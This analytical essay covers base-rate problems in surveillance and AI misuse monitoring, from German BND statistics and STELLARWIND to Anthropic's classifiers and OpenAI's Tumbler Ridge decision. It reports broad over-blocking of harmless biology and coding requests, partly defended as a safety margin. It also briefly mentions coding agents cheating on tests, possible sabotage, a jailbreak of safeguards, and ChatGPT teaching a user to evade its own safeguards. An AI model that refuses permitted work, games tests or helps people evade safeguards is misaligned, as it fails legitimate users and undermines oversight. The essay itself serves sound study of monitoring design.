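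Tests often hide the problem because they contain a much higher proportion of dangerous examples than real traffic does. A service that only just passed China's test for generative AI would refuse 95 per cent of the questions it should refuse and 5 per cent of the others. With 500 questions of each kind, 95 per cent of its refusals would be correct. If one question in a million deserved refusal, only about one refusal in 52,600 would be correct at the same rates. The service would probably do better in practice, since most real questions are nowhere near a forbidden subject, but we can't tell how much better from its test score.

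### Ten million conversations a day

Suppose an AI company handles ten million conversations a day, and one in a million, or ten a day, is seriously harmful. A monitor with 95 per cent recall would catch 9.5 of them on an average day. These numbers are invented, but the scale is realistic for a large company.

| False-positive rate | Harmful conversations flagged per day | Harmless conversations flagged per day | Correct hits |
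|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.5 | 100,000 | 1 in 10,500 |
| 0.1% | 9.5 | 10,000 | 1 in 1,050 |
| 0.01% | 9.5 | 1,000 | 1 in 106 |

The monitor in the bottom row is very good. A harmless user who has ten conversations a day would trigger it about once every three years. But anyone reviewing its hits has to go through about a hundred harmless conversations for each harmful one.

The result depends heavily on the base rate, which a company can only estimate because it doesn't know what its monitor missed. The base rate also differs between kinds of misuse. Attempts to write scam e-mails are presumably much more common than attempts to make nerve agents. If one conversation in 10,000 were harmful, the monitor in the middle row, unchanged, would catch 950 harmful conversations a day, and about one hit in 12 would be correct.

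Misbehaviour by the model itself can be more common still. A coding agent that has learned to cheat on tests might do so in one task out of twenty. If a monitor had 95 per cent recall and a 1 per cent false-positive rate, about 83 per cent of its flags would then be correct. The base-rate problem is therefore mild for frequent misbehaviour. But if something like deliberate sabotage happens once in a million tasks, almost all of the flags from a monitor with the same error rates would be false.

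When the target is rare, nearly everything a filter flags is harmless, so outsiders can estimate its false-positive rate from the share of all traffic it flags. Anthropic's newer Constitutional Classifiers refused 0.05 per cent of real requests, which would be 5,000 out of ten million. If ten of those ten million were dangerous, only one refusal in 500 would be correct, even if the classifiers caught all ten.

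### Germany's 37 million hits

Germany's foreign intelligence service, the Bundesnachrichtendienst (BND), may search international communications for terrorism, arms proliferation and a few other dangers under G 10, a law that limits the constitutional right to private communication. A telecoms operator copies the traffic on a chosen route to the BND, whose equipment tries to remove purely German messages and then searches the rest for selectors. BND staff check the hits for relevance and must delete the irrelevant ones at once. The G 10 Commission, appointed by a parliamentary panel, decides whether the BND may use the selectors it requests.

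The panel also publishes the results every year. Its account of 2010, the Bundestag's *Bericht gemäß § 14 Absatz 1 Satz 2 des Gesetzes zur Beschränkung* (2012), contains the most striking numbers. With the Bundestag report for 2009 and the Bundestag's *Bericht gemäß § 14 Absatz 1 Satz 2 des Gesetzes zur Beschränkung* (2013), which covers 2012, it gives five years of figures:

| Year | Hits | Hits the BND judged relevant | Relevant share |
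|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 2,211,790 | 394 | 1 in 5,600 |
| 2009 | 6,841,725 | 278 | 1 in 24,600 |
| 2010 | 37,338,517 | 213 | 1 in 175,000 |
| 2011 | 2,875,000 | 290 | 1 in 9,900 |
| 2012 | 851,691 | 288 | 1 in 3,000 |

Each total is the sum of the figures for the separate areas of danger. The 2008 and 2009 totals cover terrorism and arms proliferation, and the later totals also include people smuggling.

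Hits rose more than fivefold between 2009 and 2010, while the number of relevant messages fell. E-mail accounts for most of this. In the terrorism area, 10,208,525 of the 10,213,329 hits in 2010 came from e-mail, and the BND judged none of those e-mails relevant. The other 4,804 hits produced 29 relevant items, or about one in 166: 17 captures from web forums, seven sets of metadata and five voice communications. If the BND had switched off its e-mail search for terrorism that year, it would have avoided 99.95 per cent of the terrorism hits and lost nothing it judged relevant.

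The panel blamed spam. In the 2010 report, it wrote that spam made up about 90 per cent of international e-mail by general estimates. The BND's content terms could include common words connected with current events, which also appeared in many spam messages. Spam was especially heavy in the first half of 2010 and then gradually declined. In its report on 2012, the panel called this a worldwide spam wave and said that the BND had since improved its automatic selection.

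Spam is a plausible cause, because it adds many worthless messages to the traffic and those messages are more likely to match. But even if 90 per cent of the 2010 hits were spam, only about one in 17,500 of the remaining 3.7 million was relevant, a lower rate than in 2011 with all of that year's spam included. So either spam made up well over 90 per cent of the 2010 hits or something else had also changed.

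### What improved after 2010

By 2012 the BND had 98 per cent fewer hits than in 2010 and 75 more relevant ones. A stricter threshold usually costs recall, but a better filter can improve both recall and precision. The German totals look like an example, but the separate areas are less tidy:

| Area | 2010: hits / relevant | 2011: hits / relevant | 2012: hits / relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorism | 10,213,329 / 29 | 329,628 / 136 | 1,804 / 137 |
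| Arms proliferation | 27,079,533 / 180 | 2,544,936 / 56 | 849,497 / 107 |
| People smuggling | 45,655 / 4 | 436 / 98 | 390 / 44 |

For terrorism, precision rose from about one in 350,000 to one in 13 within two years. For arms proliferation, the number of relevant messages fell by more than two-thirds in 2011 and only partly recovered. There may have been less to find that year, or the new selection may have removed some useful messages along with the spam. Nobody outside the BND can tell which, since the reports don't include a figure for what the filter missed.

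For 2012 the panel also divided the selectors into identifiers, which it called "formal" selectors, and content terms. In the first half of the year the terrorism list had 1,088 identifiers and 76 content terms, the arms list had 11,591 and 1,432, and the smuggling list had 282 identifiers and no content terms. About one selector in ten was a content term, and almost all of those were on the arms list, which produced 99.7 per cent of the year's hits. The smuggling list, which had only identifiers, had the best precision, at about one in nine.

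This fits the idea that words produce more false positives than addresses, but doesn't prove it. The panel didn't report how many hits each selector produced, so a few badly chosen identifiers could be responsible. It gave no such split for 2010 either, so we can't tell whether the BND improved its results by dropping content terms. The improvement didn't come from shortening the arms list, which grew from 12,843 selectors in early 2010 to 13,023 in early 2012, while yearly hits fell by 97 per cent.

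Three members of the panel told DW (*Data monitoring*, 2013) that better surveillance techniques explained the drop. They were trying to reassure the public a few weeks after the first Snowden revelations. The end of the spam wave must have helped too, but the reports don't separate the two causes.

The BND itself decided which messages were "relevant". A message could be relevant without helping to prevent anything, and the fairly steady total of 200 to 400 a year might partly reflect how many messages the staff had time to assess properly. The figures therefore give precision by the BND's standard. We can't calculate a false-positive rate from them without knowing how many messages the BND searched.

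### A lawyer sues over the 2010 search

A German lawyer who, in 2010, had often exchanged e-mails with clients and colleagues abroad sued the government. He argued that 37 million hits were out of all proportion to the 12 e-mails the BND had found relevant across all three areas. He doubted the official explanation and thought the BND must have expanded its capacity or used very common words. He wanted the court to obtain the selector list, which the BND had blacked out, to show that it contained words like "atom" and "bomb".

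The Federal Administrative Court dismissed the case in May 2014. Its judgment, *Rechtsschutz gegen Anordnung einer strategischen Beschränkung des Telekommunikationsverkehrs durch den Bundesnachrichtendienst* (2014), depended on whether the BND had captured any of the plaintiff's e-mails. The BND had confirmed that none of the 213 relevant items was his. If his e-mails were among the 37 million irrelevant hits, the BND had already deleted them, as the law required. The law also required the BND to delete its logs at the end of the following year, so most of the 2010 logs were gone by the end of 2011, before the parliamentary panel published the 37 million figure in February 2012.

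The lawyer therefore could not prove that he was a false positive, and the court held that the doubt counted against him. It refused to lower the standard of proof, because anyone could then have challenged the surveillance in general without having been affected by it. It also saw no duty to notify everyone whose messages the BND had deleted, because identifying them would intrude on them further. In the court's view, the G 10 Commission protected such people well enough by reviewing the searches on their behalf.

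The judges never ruled on whether 37 million hits for 213 relevant messages was proportionate. Following Germany's Constitutional Court, they held that the state interferes with the right to private communication as soon as the BND receives the copied traffic and can search it. This applies even to messages that match no selector, except German domestic traffic that the equipment removes without trace. The judges therefore didn't ask for the list of selectors, which could affect whether a message became a hit but not whether the BND had captured it.

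The same lawyer sued over the 2012 searches and lost again, in the Bundesverwaltungsgericht's *Judgment of 14 December 2016* (2016). This time the court reasoned that prompt deletion had undone any interference with his rights, so there was nothing left for a court to establish.

### Biologists and programmers in 2026

When an AI safeguard stops someone by mistake, that person usually finds out immediately. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competitor. When a classifier fires, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user is notified. In the launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, Anthropic wrote that this happened in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions on average and that some of the affected requests would be harmless.

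The five per cent figure for Fable's classifiers is a hundred times the 0.05 per cent for the newer Constitutional Classifiers, but it counts sessions, which may contain dozens of requests, rather than single requests. Fable's classifiers also sent most requests about biology or chemistry to the older model, whereas the Constitutional Classifiers looked for a narrow range of dangerous content. An answer from a slightly weaker model is also a much smaller loss than a refusal.

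These false positives were deliberate. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of requests that its classifiers block even though they are probably harmless. The margin makes harmful requests less likely to get through. It also protects against small jailbreaks, because a user who gets just inside the blocked area reaches only harmless material. Fable's margin was much wider than that of any earlier Anthropic model.

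Simple decision theory supports this policy. Suppose that letting a harmful request through is K times as bad as blocking a harmless one. Blocking is worthwhile whenever the chance that a request is harmful exceeds 1 in K + 1. If the harm is a biological attack and a mistaken block means a worse answer to someone's homework question, K could easily be in the millions, and a filter may be worth having even if almost everything it blocks is harmless. An intelligence agency could defend 37 million hits in the same way, if the 213 relevant ones had prevented something terrible.

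But K should include only the harm that blocking prevents, which is sometimes very little. Three days after the launch, the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 because it had learned that Amazon researchers had got the model to find software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. Anthropic suspended access for everyone. The company then found in tests that several weaker models, including the older one that takes over when a classifier fires, could find the same vulnerabilities. It nevertheless trained a new classifier that blocks the researchers' technique more than 99 per cent of the time, and the government lifted the controls on 30 June. According to Anthropic, the new classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, even though the company's own tests indicate that attackers could find the same vulnerabilities with other models.

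The decision rule also applies to each request separately, so a filter's average precision doesn't determine how wide its margin should be. Each widening of the margin adds requests that look safer than the last, so a company might reasonably block the first thousand and still be wrong to block the next hundred thousand.

Anthropic's biology safeguards show how far a company can reduce false positives after launch. In August, *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) acknowledged that Anthropic had launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, knowing that this would frustrate legitimate users. The company had since consulted experts, rewritten the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in detail, and retrained the classifier. In its tests, the new version switched models about 85 per cent less often on biology queries. It still generally fired on harmful requests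 and on dual-use research, which can serve good or bad ends.

That gives a rough limit on the first classifier's precision. If the new classifier catches nearly everything the company wants to block, only about 15 of every 100 original biology interventions were for such requests. The other 85 mostly concerned things like lab results, symptoms and school biology.

The remaining 15 weren't necessarily dangerous either. Anthropic calls a hit a false positive only if the request is outside the area it has decided to block, and that area still includes virology, toxicology and molecular design. A vaccine researcher's question that gets sent to a weaker model therefore counts as a correct hit. As with the BND's "relevant", the organisation that runs the filter also decides what counts as a mistake, and a precision figure means little without that definition. Probably only a tiny share of these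 hits came from people who wanted to hurt someone, but Anthropic hasn't published an estimate.

Still, unlike the German lawyer, Fable's users got a notice when a classifier fired and could complain. Anthropic also keeps all traffic on models of this class for 30 days, partly to find false positives. The BND protected people by deleting their messages quickly, but this also destroyed the evidence of its mistakes. An AI company that wants to correct its filter has to keep some harmless conversations for a while, which reduces its users' privacy.

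### Who gets flagged by mistake

A monitor can have a low average false-positive rate and still flag a few people constantly. Suppose 1 per cent of harmless conversations are about toxicology and similar subjects, and the monitor flags half of those but only one in 10,000 of the rest. The overall false-positive rate is about 0.5 per cent, which sounds tolerable, but 98 per cent of the false positives fall on toxicologists and others who discuss the same subjects.

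When Fable launched, fewer than 5 per cent of all sessions triggered a classifier, but the rate was close to 100 per cent for a biologist who wanted to use the model at work. Security professionals had a similar problem, because their ordinary work is finding the weaknesses that an attacker would use.

Tests of over-refusal help expose such differences. XSTest measures how a model treats the harmless requests it is most likely to misjudge, while the refusal rate on ordinary traffic reflects the average user's experience. A company could lower that rate by attracting more users who never ask about poisons or computer security, without helping anyone who does.

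Sometimes the people affected share only vocabulary with the target. An older example is the word list used to filter C4, a huge collection of web pages for training language models. C4's makers removed every page that contained any word from a public list of "bad" words, many of them sexual. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) estimated that this removed 42 per cent of the documents in African American English and 32 per cent of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2 per cent of those in White-aligned English. Pages that mentioned gay or lesbian people were also especially likely to be removed, though many of them were neither sexual nor offensive.

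A program guessed the dialects, and those are removal rates rather than false-positive rates, since some of the pages were presumably pornographic. But pornography is unlikely to explain a sevenfold difference. The filter used a list of words, with no rule about dialect or sexuality, and some communities use those words more often in harmless ways. Someone who looked only at the total amount of text removed would not have noticed the difference. The people who wrote the missing pages probably didn't notice either, because nobody is notified and no request is blocked when a page is left out of a training set.

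One remedy for professionals is to verify who they are. Anthropic gives selected security organisations a version of the model without the cybersecurity blocks, and runs a verification programme that gives life scientists more permissive biology safeguards. Such checks work best for people at recognised institutions. A student, an amateur or a doctor at a small clinic abroad may find it harder to qualify, so the remaining false positives will tend to affect people with less standing to complain.

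### Putting filters in stages

Engineers have a good reply to the base-rate problem, which is to put filters in stages, as Anthropic did with its probe and exchange classifier. If the filters make their mistakes independently, each flag multiplies the odds again:

final odds = b ÷ (1 − b) × (r₁ ÷ f₁) × (r₂ ÷ f₂)

If ten of the ten million conversations are again harmful, and every stage has 95 per cent recall and a 1 per cent false-positive rate, a flag from one stage multiplies the odds that a conversation is harmful by 95. Flags from three stages multiply those odds by about 857,000, which is nearly enough to offset the base rate of one in a million.

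But independence is a strong assumption, because it means that the second filter wrongly flags only 1 per cent of the harmless conversations it receives, even though the first filter wrongly flagged all of them. Suppose instead that 10,000 of the harmless conversations each day, or one in a thousand, are close look-alikes, such as a pharmacist's questions about overdoses, and that every stage flags all of them. Suppose also that the stages make independent mistakes on everything else, at a rate that keeps the first stage's total at 100,000.

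| Stages | Harmful conversations flagged | False positives, independent errors | Correct hits | False positives, shared look-alikes | Correct hits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.5 | 100,000 | 1 in 10,500 | 100,000 | 1 in 10,500 |
| 2 | 9.0 | 1,000 | 1 in 112 | 10,800 | 1 in 1,200 |
| 3 | 8.6 | 10 | 1 in 2.2 | 10,007 | 1 in 1,170 |

If their errors are independent, three mediocre filters do the work of one almost perfect filter, and overall recall falls only from 95 to 86 per cent. If the same look-alikes trigger every filter, the second stage removes most of the easy mistakes and the third removes almost nothing. More stages would make the results slightly worse, because each would miss a few harmful conversations and the 10,000 look-alikes would remain. For half the final hits to be correct, fewer than one harmless conversation in a million can be flagged by every stage. That is the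 original requirement, but it now applies only to the mistakes that all the filters share.

Whether stages help therefore depends on whether they use different evidence. Two classifiers trained on the same labelled examples and applied to the same text will probably both flag the same pharmacist by mistake. A second stage can correct some of those mistakes by examining the whole exchange when the first examined only the question, and others by using the fact that the account belongs to a hospital. The BND's improved selection would have had this advantage if it was mainly a spam filter. Signs of bulk mailing have little to do with whether a message mentions a bomb, so a filter that relies on them can discard millions of false positives without discarding many relevant messages.

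Repeated flags on one account need the same caution, because some people's legitimate work is flagged often. If a monitor flags one in a thousand of most ordinary users' conversations but half of a toxicologist's, the chance of three flags in a row is one in a billion for most users and one in eight for her. A company that took three successive flags as overwhelming evidence and suspended every such account would suspend many toxicologists, and it would wrongly treat each further flag as confirmation.

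## Reviewing the hits: limited attention and the decision to act

In most organisations, a person reviews a flag before it leads to any serious consequence. An analyst reads the telex before NSA reports it, and somebody at an AI company reads the toxicologist's conversations before suspending her account. These reviewers can correct many of the filter's mistakes, but only if they have enough time to look and a sensible rule for what to do next.

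Review capacity is the number of hits that an organisation's staff can examine in a given time. The backlog is the hits that nobody has examined yet. An escalation threshold is how dangerous or certain a case must look before a reviewer passes it to someone with the power to act, such as a senior manager or the police.

### A queue of flagged conversations

In the earlier example of ten million conversations a day, the best monitor flagged about 1,000, of which nine or ten were harmful. Suppose a review takes six minutes and each reviewer spends six hours a day on reviews. One person can then handle 60 hits a day, and a team of 20 can handle 1,200, enough to review every hit with a little time to spare.

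Now suppose that hits double to 2,000 a day, perhaps because a news story prompts thousands of people to ask about nerve agents, while the number of harmful conversations stays the same. The team falls behind by 800 hits a day, and after 30 days it has a backlog of 24,000. If the reviewers take hits in order, one that arrives on the thirtieth day waits 20 days. When the news story fades and hits return to 1,000 a day, the team can reduce the backlog by only 200 a day, so clearing it takes another four months.

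The company has several ways to respond, none of them free:

| Response to 2,000 hits a day | What it requires | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Keep reading in order | Nothing new | Urgent cases wait for weeks |
| Hire | 14 more reviewers | Recruitment and training may outlast the surge |
| Read faster | 3.6 minutes per hit | More mistakes, probably on the subtle cases |
| Read the highest scores first | A reliable score | Nobody ever reads 800 hits a day |
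| Raise the monitor's threshold | One change to a setting | The monitor misses more harmful conversations |

Queues also form when a team has enough capacity on average, because hits arrive irregularly. In the simplest model in queueing theory, with one reviewer, random arrivals and varying review times, the average wait is the average review time multiplied by u ÷ (1 − u), where u is the share of time the reviewer is busy. If reviews take six minutes on average and the reviewer is busy 80 per cent of the time, hits wait an average of 24 minutes. At 95 per cent the average wait is almost two hours, and at 99 per cent it is about ten hours. Waits are much shorter when a team shares one queue, but they also rise steeply near full capacity. A manager who cuts the team because some reviewers are idle may therefore remove the spare capacity that keeps urgent cases from being delayed.

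A week's delay matters little when a hit concerns a fake-review business, but it makes review pointless when someone has described an attack planned for tomorrow. Reviewers can put urgent cases first only if they can identify those cases before anyone has read them.

### Two messages from 10 September 2001

The day before the September 11 attacks, NSA intercepted two messages in Arabic that suggested something was about to happen, but nobody translated them until 12 September. The *Final Report* (2002) of the Joint Inquiry by the two congressional intelligence committees confirmed that NSA had intercepted such messages between 8 and 10 September and distributed them only after the attacks.

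The inquiry did not publish the wording. CBS News, citing anonymous sources, gave it as "tomorrow is zero hour" and "the match begins tomorrow". *US intercepted al-Qa'ida warning on 10 September* (Buncombe, 2002) reported that NSA had ranked the messages "high priority" but not "top priority". If so, NSA had a system for putting urgent material first and had placed these two messages in the second rank before anyone translated them.

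A faster translation probably would not have stopped the attacks. The messages gave no place, target or method, and officials could not establish that they referred to the attacks at all. Between May and July that year, NSA had already reported at least 33 communications that suggested an attack might be imminent. A prompt translation would have added another vague warning, and officials would have had less than a day to work out what it meant.

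The shortage of linguists was real, though. The Joint Inquiry found backlogs of untranslated material across the intelligence agencies and a "readiness level" of only 30 per cent in the languages that mattered most for terrorism, meaning that qualified linguists were doing only 30 per cent of the work. The inquiry dated the figure to before the attacks, but the NSA official who supplied it was describing 2002, when the agency had moved many linguists into counterterrorism from work they knew better. Adding reviewers can lower the quality of review for a while. Before the attacks, the FBI had not reviewed or translated 35 per cent of the Arabic material from court-approved surveillance.

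An earlier case shows that people can read a message and still misjudge it. In the first months of 2000, the agencies learned that a man called "Khaled" had been in touch with a place in the Middle East with suspected links to terrorism, but they didn't know where he was. According to the Joint Inquiry, they reported only some of this information, partly because they judged the rest unrelated to terrorism. After the attacks they worked out that the caller was Khalid al-Mihdhar, one of the hijackers, who had been living in the United States at the time. The information had got through the queue, so the mistake was in how people assessed it. This failure may have done more harm than the other, since the agencies had more than a year in which to find him.

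### The FBI follows every lead

After September 11 the FBI went to the other extreme. On 4 October 2001 President Bush secretly authorised NSA to collect communications inside the United States without court orders, in a programme codenamed STELLARWIND. The inspectors general of five agencies and departments reviewed the programme in a classified report, Offices of Inspectors General (2009). The government released the report with many deletions in 2015, after *The New York Times* sued.

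STELLARWIND collected the content of some international calls and e-mails, but most of the tips that reached the FBI came from metadata, which for a phone call means the two numbers, the date, the time and the duration. NSA started with a number it linked to a suspected terrorist, found the numbers in contact with it, then the numbers in contact with those, and passed the American ones to the FBI. In a later sample, about 88 per cent of the tips were phone numbers and the rest were e-mail addresses. The programme is therefore evidence about how an organisation follows up its hits, not about how well keywords work.

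An FBI team disguised the source of each tip and sent the tip to a local office, often with an instruction to investigate. Agents searched government and commercial databases for the number's owner and sometimes interviewed that person. Then they usually closed the case. None of the agents the inspectors asked could remember opening an investigation because of such a check.

In January 2006 about 30 FBI analysts spent a week tracing what had happened to a random sample of tips from the programme's first four years. They called a tip "significant" if it had led the FBI to identify a terrorist, deport a suspected one or recruit an informant who could report on terrorists. By this standard, 1.2 per cent of the tips were significant. A second study covered every e-mail tip from August 2004 to January 2006 and found none that were significant, although many of those investigations were still open.

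The 1.2 per cent figure may understate the share of useful tips. FBI headquarters had discarded 28 per cent of the sampled tips as unimportant without sending them to a local office, and local offices had not reported a result for another 22 per cent. Only half the sample therefore had a known outcome, and the study counted the rest as insignificant. If the tips sent to local offices without a reported result were as useful as those with one, the overall share would rise to about 1.7 per cent. The definition was also strict, since a tip that led the FBI to open a full investigation didn't count unless it also produced one of the three results.

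One in 83 is a respectable precision for a search for terrorists. At the BND's worst, only one hit in 175,000 was even relevant. Robert Mueller, the FBI director, had a point when he told the inspectors that a low percentage of hits was no reason to dismiss a programme.

But Mueller also told them that after September 11 his philosophy was that "no lead goes unaddressed". This amounts to an escalation threshold of almost zero, and it burdened local offices. One supervisor complained that headquarters had made them "insurance carriers", responsible for every number on the list but without the information to decide which ones to check first. The tips often left out the number of calls, how long they lasted and who else used the foreign phone. Because the programme was so secret, agents also couldn't find out where a tip came from or how reliable the source was.

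The missing details made it harder to assess the calls. Agents in Seattle found that several people had received calls from a suspicious foreign number because relatives without a telephone at home had used a pre-paid service at a local shop. NSA may have been right that a terrorist used the number, but the shop's other customers used it too. The same problem arises when an AI monitor gives a reviewer a score of 0.93 without showing which sentence caused it. The reviewer has to spend time working out the reason for the flag before assessing it.

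The Offices of Inspectors General concluded that STELLARWIND had value in some cases but generally played a limited role in the FBI's work against terrorism. They recommended that the FBI regularly assess whether it should use its limited resources to investigate all such leads. They also pointed out that the FBI had checked many people in the United States who turned out to have no connection with terrorism, and had kept what it found, which could include their employers, foreign travel and relatives' names.

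Michael Hayden, who ran NSA at the time, thought the dead ends had some value because they helped show that terrorists were less embedded in the country than people had feared. That is a fair argument, but it depends on local offices recording their results, which they hadn't done for more than a fifth of the sampled tips.

### What OpenAI knew about the Tumbler Ridge account

On 10 February 2026 Jesse Van Rootselaar, an 18-year-old, killed eight people and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account the previous June.

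OpenAI's fullest account of its decision is a letter from O'Leary (2026), its vice-president of global policy, to Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister. According to the letter, an automated system detected the account and sent it to human reviewers, who decided that the user had broken OpenAI's rules. OpenAI closed her account. The reviewers also considered whether to tell the police, but they did not find "credible and imminent planning", so OpenAI did not contact the police.

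The chats described gun violence, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI debated calling police about suspected Canadian shooter’s chats* (2026). Owen and Hayes (2026) wrote in *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, a memo to Canadian ministers, that OpenAI's systems had flagged her conversations several times that month. Fortune's *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town OpenAI failed to alert police* (2026), citing a *Wall Street Journal* investigation, reports that about a dozen employees debated whether to alert the authorities. Some wanted to, but the company's leaders decided against it, according to *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, a statement by Edelson, a law firm critical of OpenAI.

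The monitor had worked, and a dozen people had considered the case, far more attention than most hits get. The outcome depended on the escalation threshold, not on a backlog. *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (Geist, 2026) quotes OpenAI's standard for telling the police, which was an "imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". Edelson cites the company's reason for setting a high bar, which it gave to the *Globe and Mail*: referring users too often could cause "distress" to a young person if officers arrived unannounced.

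The standard requires violence to be both likely ("credible") and soon ("imminent"). The attack came almost eight months after the ban, so the reviewers may well have been right that nothing was imminent in June. But a threat can be credible without being imminent, and reviewers applying a rule that requires both will miss it, however careful they are.

The ban made this worse, because it closed the account in which later planning might have shown up. An intelligence agency that considers someone worrying but not yet dangerous can go on listening. A company that bans a user and tells nobody stops helping that person, but it also loses its best chance of noticing if the threat becomes imminent. OpenAI has a system for recognising banned users who return, but according to O'Leary, it found Van Rootselaar's second account only after her name became public. It then gave the information to the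 police. The Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) confirmed that OpenAI had contacted them after the attack (Vancouver Sun, *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT*, 2026).

In September, an American journalist published some of the user's conversations and learned that ChatGPT had taught the user how to get around its safeguards (Vennavally-Rao, 2026, *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises 'serious questions' about OpenAI*). That is a fault in the product as well as a warning about the user. A reviewer who considers only whether the user is dangerous could easily overlook the fault, and neither banning the user nor calling the police would fix it.

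### New rules for telling the police

OpenAI had loosened its criteria some months before the letter, with advice from experts in mental health, behaviour and law enforcement. A user no longer has to mention a target, a method and a time before OpenAI will consider the risk imminent. O'Leary wrote that under the new criteria the company would refer the June 2025 account to the police if it found the account today. She also promised a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic checks of the thresholds in OpenAI's automated systems.

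The statement is easier to make after eight deaths than before them, but it is still informative. With the same monitor and the same evidence in the account, a different rule would have led to a different decision.

Canadian politicians wanted more. The Logic reported that federal ministers had threatened to legislate if OpenAI did not change its procedures quickly. *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026) reported that in March Solomon asked the company to review again every message it had flagged in the past year and reconsider whether to refer it to the RCMP. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, has called for a national threshold for reporting by AI companies. In September, The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change after Tumbler Ridge* (2026) reported that the province had asked for a change in criminal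 law to make AI accountable.

Geist, a Canadian law professor, argued instead for more transparency about how companies make these decisions. Nobody has good real figures, but an invented example illustrates the case for his caution. Suppose a company's reviewers see 5,000 accounts a year whose users describe violence in alarming detail, and five of those users will go on to attack someone. A strict rule sends 500 accounts to the police, including those of two of the five attackers. A looser rule sends all 5,000, and so includes all five attackers.

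The looser rule adds 4,500 referrals to find three more attackers, or one in 1,500. If each referral takes an officer five hours, the extra work would occupy about 13 officers full-time, which is not much for several countries to share. The harm to the other 4,497 people is harder to dismiss. Some are novelists, and some are unhappy teenagers who may stop confiding in anyone after the police visit. The benefit is also uncertain, since the police may visit a future attacker and find no grounds to act. Even so, preventing three shootings would justify many awkward visits. Whether the looser rule is right seems to depend on how often the police can prevent an attack, and a company can't learn that unless the police tell it what happened, a problem the FBI also had with its local offices.

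A lower threshold at the company also gives the police more work, and their review capacity is also limited. If the referrals arrive with little context, the police will be like the FBI supervisors who couldn't tell which numbers to check first.

American law leaves most of the decision to disclose to the company. A provider may disclose a user's messages if it reasonably believes that someone is in immediate danger of death or serious injury, but it has no clear duty to do so (de Mello Barreto, 2025, *Balancing Safety and Privacy*). OpenAI (2026) applies much the same test when a government asks for a user's data in an emergency.

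American providers must report child sexual abuse material when they find it, without having to judge whether harm is imminent. OpenAI made 126,597 such reports in the first half of 2026, or about 700 a day, according to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*. Escalation is routine because the law requires it and the category is clearly defined. This approach works less well for threats of violence, because a description of a shooting may be a plan, a story or a fantasy, whereas a picture's content can be enough to show that it is illegal.

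A duty to report can also discourage companies from monitoring. The law on child abuse material requires companies to report what they find but not to search for it, and American courts have relied on this distinction in upholding the law. de Mello Barreto warns that under a similar law for AI misuse, some companies might choose not to look. OpenAI would have had nothing to refer in June 2025 if it had not been monitoring for violence.

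### How automated and human reviewers divide the work

OpenAI earlier described a process, summarised in Gizmodo's *OpenAI gives us a glimpse of how it monitors for misuse*, in which its system flagged conversations where someone seemed to be planning to harm others. Human reviewers then read these conversations and could report an imminent threat to the police.

A later statement, OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety*, describes more steps. An automated flag leads to a review of the context, because the systems may detect a worrying signal without capturing what the user meant. That review can end in a ban, a dismissal of the flag or a more detailed review by people. Banned users can appeal. Only some of the cases that people examine in detail lead to a referral.

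The arrangement makes sense because some errors are much harder to undo than others. A company can reverse a mistaken ban in a minute, but it can't undo a police visit or the consequences of staying silent about a real threat. It should therefore spend most of its human attention on the few cases where it might call the police, and let software dismiss the obvious false alarms.

### What AI reviewers would change

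A language model could replace the 20 reviewers in the queue example. It can read all 1,000 conversations in minutes, at any hour and in most languages, so the two Arabic messages of 10 September would not have to wait for a linguist. NSA's analysts reviewed about 150,000 telegrams a month under SHAMROCK, and a company could now put that many through a model in a morning.

The gain is large even if the model is fairly mediocre. Suppose it reviews the 1,000 daily hits and keeps 95 per cent of the harmful ones and 5 per cent of the harmless ones. The human team then receives about 59 cases a day instead of 1,000, and can spend two hours on each instead of six minutes. If hits double, the reviewers still have more than an hour per case.

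Those figures assume that the model and the monitor make independent mistakes. If half of the harmless hits look so much like harmful ones that the model misclassifies them too, people would receive about 530 cases a day and have 13 minutes for each. That is a much smaller improvement, but it still doubles the time they had before, so the reply is right about volume.

Shared blind spots do more damage among the cases the model dismisses, because no person sees them. In this example, those cases include about 170 harmful conversations a year. Human reviewers with six minutes per case might well miss more, but 20 people have different habits and suspicions, so one may catch a kind of case that another dismisses. A single model that is too lenient with users who claim to be writing a novel will tend to make the same mistake every time. Running it three times and taking a vote reduces only its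 random errors.

When some of a dozen employees want to call the police and others don't, their managers learn from the disagreement that the case is close. They wouldn't learn this from a model that rates the same conversation "low risk", unless the company has designed it to report uncertainty. Similarly, a person who reads only the model's summary of a conversation can't easily notice what the model left out.

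The problem is worse when the monitor is looking for misbehaviour by an AI system. If a coding agent and its reviewer are copies of the same model, whatever led the agent to think a forbidden shortcut was acceptable may also lead the reviewer to approve it.

Inexpensive AI review doesn't settle the escalation threshold either. Suppose an excellent AI reviewer had read the Tumbler Ridge account in June 2025 and estimated a 2 per cent chance that the user would attack someone within a year. That would be a far better basis for a decision than most reviewers have, but someone would still have to decide whether 2 per cent is enough to send the police to a teenager's home. The model could apply a rule, but only after people had chosen one. And because the company could examine many more conversations, it would find many more borderline cases. The bottleneck would no longer be reading conversations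 but deciding which ones to report, and then the capacity of the police to respond.

Someone also has to answer for the decision. After Tumbler Ridge, Canadian ministers summoned OpenAI's staff to Ottawa to explain themselves, and in April the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town. Eby called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient", according to Fortune. If software had closed the case, the ministers would have had the same complaint, but the person who made the choice would have been harder to find, because that person would have been whoever set the threshold, perhaps a year earlier and without any particular user in mind.

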